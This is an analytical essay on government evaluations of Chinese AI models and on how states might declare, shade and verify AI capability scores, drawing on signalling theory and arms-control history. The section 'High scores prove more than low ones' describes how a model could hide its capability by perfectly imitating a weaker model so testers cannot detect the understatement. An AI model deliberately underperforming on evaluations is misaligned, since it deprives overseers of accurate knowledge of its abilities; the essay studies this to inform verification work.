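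The model also assumes that one number can describe a system's ability on every kind of task. V4 Pro fits this assumption poorly, because it trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points in hacking but by only 5 on FrontierScience. A buyer who wants a science assistant would learn little from the 460-point gap.

CAISI calculates the lag in months by finding the American model with about the same ability and checking when it came out. This can make small differences in ability look large. If GPT-5 had about 800 points, like V4 Pro, American models gained about 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and another 261 in the two months to GPT-5.5 in April. A model two months behind would therefore score about 200 points higher than one eight months behind, which is less than American models gained between February and April.

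### The case against CAISI's figure

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes open AI models, attacked CAISI's first DeepSeek report as industrial policy presented as science. He objected to the report's private benchmarks because outsiders could not reproduce the results. He also complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, though the report had included OpenAI's open model gpt-oss.

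Hartford is right that nobody outside can check a secret test, but if CAISI published its tasks, they would no longer be held out.

Critics can make a similar case about V4 Pro, because CAISI made two of the three tests on which the model did worst, and only CAISI can run PortBench. But US government authorship alone does not explain a Chinese model's low score. The third test, ARC-AGI-2, belongs to an independent foundation, and V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on it. CAISI also built the three mathematics tests, and V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all of them.

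The government's interest in the result is still a reason for caution. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricts chip exports to China and wants foreign customers to buy American technology. A low score for a Chinese model suggests that the restrictions are working and gives foreign customers a reason to buy American models. But a high score could help officials argue for tighter restrictions, much as high estimates of the number of Soviet missiles helped the US Air Force argue for more missiles of its own.

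CAISI committed in advance to the tests it would use on V4 Pro, so it could not drop those on which the model did well. This precaution was useful but incomplete, because CAISI had known since 2025 that DeepSeek's models were weakest at software and hacking. It could have chosen harder tests in those subjects knowing roughly how V4 Pro would score. It could also have chosen them because the strongest models were doing too well on the old ones.

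CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings, which also makes it unlikely that CAISI set up V4 Pro badly. But the one DeepSeek score it reproduced, about 90%, was on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Matching that score does not show that CAISI's scaffold suited V4 Pro on long programming tasks.

CAISI's test of a later Chinese model, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, is better evidence of good faith. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written for mathematics questions, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. A tester who wanted GLM-5.2 to do badly could have left the prompt out, and few readers would have noticed.

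CAISI probably did not deliberately skew its V4 Pro scores. Its estimate of an eight-month lag is reasonable for the mix of tests it chose, but a different mix could easily have given five or six months.

### What British testers found

AISI has less obvious reasons to want Chinese models to do badly, and it runs its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put recent open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for the open models of 2025.

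AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even when it was new.

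The British and American estimates for the two models are as follows.

| Model | Measured by | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek, in its own words | Reasoning | 3–6 months |
| V4 Pro | UK | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| V4 Pro | UK | Simulated network attack | more than 7 months |
| V4 Pro | US | Five subjects | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
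| GLM-5.2 | US | Hacking | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK | Simulated network attack | under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US | Four subjects | 6 months |

CAISI and AISI both likened GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6. This agreement is the best reason to trust CAISI's measurements, because AISI used different tasks from CAISI's.

Their headline lags for V4 Pro are harder to compare because CAISI tested Chinese models against American ones in five subjects, while AISI tested open models against closed ones in hacking alone. Hacking was one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects in CAISI's tests, so the difference in subject cannot explain why AISI's short tasks gave a shorter lag. The type of hacking task probably matters more, since AISI found a lag of five months on short tasks and more than seven on a long attack. AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence, though, because it has fewer tests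 of that kind.

AISI also warns that it probably underestimated open models slightly, because it did not adapt its methods to bring out their full capabilities. The same may be true of CAISI, which used a general-purpose scaffold. But both institutes may have underestimated the American models too, so it is unclear whether better testing would show a shorter lag.

Z.ai made a bolder claim than DeepSeek, placing GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and 75% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 87%. Z.ai probably overstated the model's coding ability, since SWE-bench Verified is public and a secret American test therefore cannot explain the whole difference.

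Z.ai published no hacking scores, although CAISI's estimates put GLM-5.2 closer to the American frontier in hacking than overall. Most customers probably don't buy a model for its hacking ability, and a high score might have alarmed Washington. If Beijing had declared only the results that Z.ai advertised, it would have overstated how well GLM-5.2 codes and left out its hacking ability.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

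Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable than the best American models but more capable than GLM-5.2. The main test was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks.

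The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it six and seven times.

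The gap looks much smaller against slightly older models. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, published the same month, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. Kimi K3 was therefore 44 points behind the best American models but only about 9 behind GPT-5.5, a model from April. The comparison is rough because CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 changed from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two reports, which may mean the set-up changed slightly.

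The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which is right for comparing what two governments could use. The gap between the public versions would be smaller, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Kimi K3 had done far better on its developer's general benchmarks. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to those benchmarks at the expense of wider ability. The Decoder suggested another explanation, based on an accusation by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Those outputs would have contained little about hacking, because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests. If The Decoder is right, Kimi K3's general scores could be accurate and its weakness in hacking real.

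The joint test covered only hacking, so it cannot show which of these explanations is right. The institutes called the test preliminary, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

### How officials and state media used the figures

Politicians left out most of these qualifications. NIST's announcement of CAISI's first DeepSeek report quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He also called relying on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the findings would win support for a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. After the Kimi K3 test, Lutnick said that the model remained behind America's leading ones, without limiting the claim to hacking.

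The administration also controls what CAISI publishes. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order called for classified tests of AI hacking. Senator Ted Budd objected to the pause in a letter and praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

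The July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out after that instruction, and both put a Chinese model behind the American frontier. If officials allowed CAISI to publish only such reports, the public would get a distorted picture even if every score were accurate. There is no public evidence that CAISI has withheld a report favourable to a Chinese model, but the more of CAISI's testing the government classifies, the harder this would be to rule out.

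In its October article on the narrowing gap, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily cited Stanford University's AI Index, which had put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. It also quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who estimated the lag at two to three months, but it did not mention CAISI's estimate of eight months. A small percentage gap and a long lag can both be correct, because percentage gaps shrink when both models solve most of the tasks. In late November, however, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

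China's government also has test results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, tested the safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. But most of the results the institute has published don't name the models, according to the newsletter ChinAI. A foreign government could learn from them that some Chinese models carry high risks, but usually not which ones.

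## How much a distorted declaration still tells the other side

If China declared a score for an unreleased model, the United States would have to decide how far to believe it. Even a badly wrong score could be useful, just as a claim by Khrushchev to have 50 missiles would have been useful to the Americans, who expected at least 140. The score's usefulness would depend mostly on whether the receiving state could predict how its rival distorts scores.

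### The arithmetic of shading

A declared score has three parts:

declared score = true capability + shading + measurement error

True capability is the score a perfect, full-effort test would give. Shading is positive if the state overstates its capability and negative if it understates it. Measurement error covers luck and honest mistakes, such as an unusually easy set of tasks.

Suppose the two countries measure ability on a scale like CAISI's. Before Beijing declares its result, Washington has its own estimate of the Chinese model's ability, with a standard deviation of 100 points. Washington therefore thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true score is within 100 points of its estimate. American models took about three months to gain 100 points in late 2025 and early 2026. Measurement error has a standard deviation of 30 points.

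If Washington knows that China always adds 50 points to its declared score, it can subtract them and average the corrected score with its own estimate, giving more weight to the more precise of the two. If the two have uncertainties of 100 and 30 points, the combined estimate has an uncertainty of 1/√(1/100² + 1/30²), or about 29 points, whether China always adds 50 points or 500.

Suppose instead that China is equally likely to add 100 points or subtract 100, and Washington can't tell which. The distortion acts as an extra error, making the total error √(100² + 30²), or about 104 points. The best linear estimate, which moves by a fixed fraction of a point for each point in the declared score, leaves an uncertainty of about 72 points.

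Washington could reduce this uncertainty to about 70 points on average by working out the odds that each possible score is an overstatement. A score 200 points above its expectation is about 97% likely to be an overstatement, because if it were an understatement, the model would be about 300 points better than Washington thought. But a score that exactly matches its expectation is nearly useless, because the model is probably about 92 points better or worse than the score suggests, and the uncertainty is still 96 points.

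Strong states might also understate their capability to calm rivals, while weak ones overstate theirs to deter them. Suppose the declared score moves by only half a point for each point of capability. If Washington knows this rule, it can correct for it by doubling the difference between the declared score and the one it expected, but this also doubles the measurement error, to 60. Combined with what Washington already expected, the corrected score leaves an uncertainty of about 51. If a state declared 60 whatever its capability, to keep two rivals quiet at once, they would learn nothing about its capability from the score.

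| How China shades its score | Uncertainty left (points) |
|---|---|
| China declares nothing | 100 |
| By a fixed amount that Washington knows | 29 |
| Strong states down and weak states up, by a rule that Washington knows | 51 |
| Up or down by 100, with equal odds | 72 |

In each case so far, Washington understands how China behaves. If it is instead sure that China always adds 100 points, when China actually subtracts 100 half the time, its typical error rises to about 133, and it would have done better to ignore the declaration. If it takes every score at face value, its typical error is about 96, so the declaration hardly helps.

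### What a state can say when lying is free

So far, we have assumed that a state shades its results in a fixed pattern, but a state would choose what to declare knowing that its rival will be suspicious. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this kind of exchange. A sender knows something the receiver does not, and sends a message that by itself makes neither of them better or worse off. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

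In a simple version of the model, a state's true score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the state wants its rival to believe a figure ten points higher. If the rival believed exact figures, the state would always add ten, and the rival would soon stop believing them. The state can still credibly say whether its score is above or below 30. The rival then guesses the middle of the declared range, either 15 or 65. A state whose score is exactly 30 would like its rival to believe 40, which is equally far from both guesses, so it has no preference between them. A state with any other score prefers the guess for the range its score is actually in, so it has no reason to misreport the range.

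| Points the state would like to add | What it can credibly convey | Uncertainty left (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact score | 0 |
| 5 | One of three ranges: 0–13, 13–47 or 47–100 | 13 |
| 10 | One of two ranges: 0–30 or 30–100 | 18 |
| 25 or more | Nothing | 29 |

Crawford and Sobel also found that the receiver can learn more from the exchange when the two sides want more similar things. The United States and China might both want to avoid an accidental war, but they disagree about who should lead in AI. If a state could declare any score without penalty and nobody could check it, a declared score of 87 would therefore mean little more than "high".

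That probably understates how much a rival can learn from a signed declaration, since the rival may be able to check it later and punish a false one. But the model also overstates how much the receiver can learn, because it assumes that the receiver knows which way the sender would like to mislead it. If Washington doesn't know that, even a declaration of "high" is ambiguous, because it might come from a weak state that wants to deter attack.

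### Why silence can look bad

A state that can prove its claims is in a different position. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the missing facts are bad, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument in a 1980 paper.

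Suppose four states have scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and all want to look strong. If none of them proves its score, a rival will assume each has the average, 60. The states with 90 and 70 therefore gain by proving theirs. The rival then assumes that a silent state has 40, the average of the other two, so the state with 50 proves its score as well. The state with 30 gains nothing by proving its score, but the rival can infer it because only that state is still silent.

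Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A government could read selected test results the same way. If China wanted to look strong, ran ten tests and published only scores of 90, 85 and 80, Washington should assume that the other seven were 80 or lower.

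A state that wants to look strong could prove its model's hacking ability by letting its rival write new hacking tasks and watch the model solve them. A state that refused such a test would then look weak.

To interpret a state's refusal to test, a rival needs to know that the state has a model to test. A government that refuses may have nothing better than its public models. Milgrom suggested modelling a salesman who might have fewer facts than the buyer thinks, but did not pursue the idea. Refusal is even harder to interpret if the state might want to look weak, because it could then be hiding either weakness or strength.

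### When some states are better at gaming a test

States also differ in how well they can manipulate a score. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses people who differ both in how they would act if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can improve on that behaviour to get a better result. When more depends on the result, observers learn more from these people's actions about their ability to game the judgement and less about their natural behaviour. Similarly, if a high AI score brought large rewards, a rival might learn more from it about how well a laboratory tunes its models to tests than about what the models can do.

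A follow-up by Frankel and Kartik, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), gives a formula for this:

x = η + mβγ

Here x is the observed score and η is what the score would have been without gaming. The other terms are how easy the test is to game (m), how strongly the receiver responds to each point of the score (β) and the sender's gaming ability (γ). In one version, γ is instead how much the sender wants a high score. It can then be negative, which would fit a state that wants to look weak.

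In their numerical example, natural scores and gaming ability vary by the same amount and are unrelated. If natural scores have a standard deviation of 100, a receiver that takes declared scores at face value (β = 1) has a typical error of 100, even after subtracting the average amount of gaming, which is no better than ignoring the scores. If it keeps adjusting its response to fit the scores it receives, it settles at β = 0.68, with a typical error of about 56. Committing in advance to β = 0.59 would reduce the error slightly, to about 54, because states would game the test less. But once the scores had arrived, the receiver would be tempted to break that commitment and use β = 0.74.

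In this example the promise gains only two points, and a US president could hardly bind a successor to it. The more useful lesson for an agreement is to keep the stakes low. China's declarations would be less informative if Washington tightened its chip restrictions with every point China declared.

Frankel and Kartik also found that showing people's actions to more observers can leave the original observers worse informed. This is an argument for states to exchange scores confidentially, so that investors and customers don't see them.

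### High scores prove more than low ones

Solving a new task without help shows that a model can do it, but failing may mean that the testers used a poor scaffold or that someone trained the model to fail. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can put a lower limit on a model's capability but not an upper one. They cite a test of finding and exploiting one kind of software flaw, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded only 5% of the time. With a new scaffold, the same model succeeded 71% of the time when given one attempt and 100% when given several.

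Better testing would not fully solve this. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves a version of the result that holds however hard the testers try. The proof concerns which inputs a model can tell apart, an ability it needs for any task that depends on the difference. Someone with normal colour vision can pretend to be colour-blind by giving the same answer for red and green. But a colour-blind person can't pretend to see the difference for long, because a tester who keeps showing them red and green cards will find out. Similarly, a model can hide that it makes finer distinctions than its tester, but not that it makes coarser ones.

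A tester who sees only a model's answers cannot detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. Mahran assumes that the stronger model knows how the tester sees things and can produce a perfect copy. In practice, an imitation may contain mistakes. A tester with access to the model's weights (its internal numbers) may also be able to expose the imitation by adding random noise to them, but a rival would rarely have the weights of a secret model.

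A high score on a held-out test is strong but imperfect evidence of capability. If a model solves 87 of 100 new tasks, chance could explain a few of the successes, but its true success rate is very likely to be at least 81%. The testers also have to be sure that the model solved the tasks itself. If American officials sent tasks to a server in Beijing, human hackers could solve some of them, or the server could pass them on to a stronger American model. A short time limit would make it harder for people to solve the tasks, and cutting the server off from the internet would prevent it from passing them to other models.

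Secret tests therefore curb overstatement but do little about understatement. Suppose that in the earlier example, where China added or subtracted 100 points with equal odds, secret tests stopped it from adding any. It would then declare its true score half the time and 100 points too few the other half. The best linear estimate of its true score would have an uncertainty of about 50 points instead of 72, but every remaining false declaration would understate China's capability.

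The same asymmetry prevents Milgrom's argument from working in reverse. If weak states could prove that they were weak, they would do so to reassure their rivals, who would then assume that a silent state was strong. But a weak state can't prove that its model would fail with a better scaffold. It can only declare a low score, which a strong state could also declare.

### Are shaded declarations worth having?

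One conclusion from this asymmetry is that declarations would mislead. Secret tests would expose an exaggeration, which may frighten a rival but gives the state no new ability. They would miss a state that was hiding a real advantage, perhaps for a surprise attack. A government that received low scores from a rival for years might then cut defence spending just when it needed to spend more.

An agreement might also make officials less willing to act on their doubts. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, American officials might avoid challenging a suspiciously low Chinese score to keep the talks going.

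A distorted declaration can still help a government that has other evidence. Suppose American intelligence has its own estimate of the Chinese model's score, with an error of 60 points. That estimate alone would reduce Washington's uncertainty from 100 points to about 51. Suppose China then declares a score that is 100 points too high or too low, with equal odds. The two possible true scores are 200 points apart, so Washington could use its estimate to identify the direction of the distortion correctly about 95% of the time. Its average uncertainty would fall to about 38 points.

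In this example, the declaration is more useful because Washington can use the intelligence to correct it. The calculation only works if the intelligence is independent of the declaration. If Chinese officials fed American spies false reports that matched the declared score, Washington would become more confident without becoming more accurate. The calculation also works less well for small distortions. An intelligence error of 60 points is too large to show whether China has added or subtracted 20, although a distortion that small would do less damage.

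More accurate information might not make both sides safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a finding that a moratorium on superintelligence is stable in a wider range of circumstances if states are less certain who is ahead. A state that learned it had a large lead might decide to keep racing. Even a perfectly accurate test result wouldn't show what a state intends to do with its AI. In the games that *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes, the main uncertainty is whether a state that gained a decisive advantage would use it to violate its rival's sovereignty.

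These are reasons to be careful about what an agreement promises, but the case for declarations seems stronger, as long as the receiving state doesn't treat a low score as proof of weakness. Washington would be estimating Chinese capability anyway, and would be no worse off with one more piece of evidence if it knew how to discount it. A government that would relax its defences because of an unverified low score would be better off without the declaration.

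### Penalties and track records

A state has less reason to lie if it expects its rival to catch and punish it. Suppose a state gains 20 from declaring a false score and loses 50 if caught, perhaps because its rival cancels a trade deal. On average, it gains from lying as long as the chance of detection is below 40%. If the rival can detect 60% of overstated scores but only 10% of understated ones, the expected penalty is 30 for overstating and 5 for understating, so it would deter a state from overstating but not from understating.

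To deter understatement as well, the penalty would have to be more than 200. But an honest state could then lose that much because its engineers chose a poor scaffold, so it might refuse to sign the agreement. States would accept the penalty more readily if it applied only when the rival could prove intent, but the rival could rarely prove it.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theoretical studies assume either that people can't lie or that lying carries no penalty. Declarations would fall in between. Kartik's earlier paper, *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003), analyses senders who can use both messages that carry no penalty for lying and messages that do. As the penalty approaches zero, his model becomes almost the same as one with no penalty at all. If penalties are weak, a signed declaration might therefore be little more credible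 than a statement at a press conference.

Repeated declarations can be informative even if every one of them is false. If China adds the same number of points each time, the distortion cancels out when Washington subtracts one score from the next. With an error of 30 points in each score, the change would have an error of about 42 points (30 × √2), which might be small enough to show whether Chinese progress was speeding up. The distortion doesn't cancel out if China lowers its scores by testing with a small computing budget, because that hides more of a newer model's ability than an older one's.

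A track record is more useful when some of the models later become public. Suppose China declares a score for a secret model, then releases it, and Washington tests it with the same error of 30 points. If China had added or subtracted 100 points, Washington could tell which from this single retest about 99% of the time. If China shaded its next declaration in the same direction, Washington could correct for it and reduce its uncertainty to about 31 points, almost as low as if it had known the shading from the start.

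Knowing that Washington could test released models, China could declare honest scores for those and false ones for models it planned to keep secret. Several accurate declarations would give Washington good reason to believe the next one, so China would gain more from a false one. Released models are therefore a good check on a laboratory's usual testing methods but a poorer check on its government's honesty about secret systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly points out that inspecting only public products would miss violations involving non-public systems.

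A state can make its track record more convincing by limiting its own choices. For example, it could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each secret model when it declares the score. If it later released the model, outsiders could confirm that it was the version the state had tested. The state would also have to agree in advance to let outsiders retest a random sample of its secret models after a year, so that it would not know which scores it could safely falsify.

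### Checking a score without giving away secrets

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that a developer's own test results provide "very little confidence" unless someone can check them. It suggests that inspectors could watch the tests, or that the two sides could use a data centre they both trust. They could also run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip could confirm which model it had tested without revealing the model's weights or the test questions.

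In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough to resist a determined government. Even a secure chip would show only that the declaring state had run the right model, not that it had tried hard to get a good score. They suggested requiring proof of sufficient effort, but warned that such proof might be impossible for very advanced systems. Spies, whistleblowers and signs that a powerful model is already in use in the economy might help. But two important uses, developing better AI and hacking, may leave few signs visible to outsiders.

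A stricter inspection would catch more lies, but it might reveal secrets that the inspecting state could use in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs inspections that are thorough enough to deter cheating but don't reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement, and sometimes no such inspection is possible.

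Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. Spies could see a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. The British Admiralty accepted that small excesses in tonnage would go unnoticed but expected to detect large ones. Germany's overweight battleships suggest this expectation was somewhat optimistic. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed its low stocks of war material. A state that wants to look stronger than it is may refuse inspectors for the same reason.

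Coe and Vaynman suggest that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors because the United States was trying to overthrow him, and inspections of his palaces and security service would have helped it do so. They cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for the rival explanation, that Saddam wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had banned weapons. That conclusion may be too strong, since the Iraq Survey Group's interviews suggested that he did want this, but recordings of Saddam's meetings show that officials worried about inspections endangering the regime. If fear of a coup was his main reason, the Iraqi case shows that a state with no banned weapons may still refuse to prove that it has none.

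The United States and the Soviet Union avoided the trade-off in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The Americans had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their factories. The two sides settled for more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether each missile leaving the site was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

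AI may be harder to inspect than missiles. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to superintelligence. In this argument, inspections need to be more intrusive when a banned activity looks like a permitted one, and they reveal more about a state's other military work when the technology is closely tied to it. A data centre that trains a model for hacking may look much like one that trains a model for customer service. *The Manhattan Trap* still gives a fairly optimistic view of inspection, because states could keep the computers that train their most advanced systems away from those that run military AI.

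A secure test of an AI model would resemble the missile sensor because it would reveal little beyond a score. It would work much better against overstatement than against understatement, as these invented figures illustrate. As before, they assume that a rival needs more than a 40% chance of detecting a lie to deter it. They also assume that the inspecting state would break the agreement if it learned secrets worth more than 30.

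| What the rival may do | Chance of catching an overstated score | Chance of catching an understated score | Value of the secrets revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the declaration | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Run its own tasks on a secure chip | 60% | 10% | 10 |
| Retrain and modify the model | 90% | 50% | 60 |

The secure chip would deter overstatement with acceptable drawbacks. To have a good chance of catching an understated score, the rival's engineers would have to try improving the model themselves, with better scaffolds and extra training. In doing so, they would learn a lot about how the model worked and how to defend against it. A state that had honestly declared a low score might accept this if its model contained few secrets, but a state with the world's best model would almost certainly refuse.
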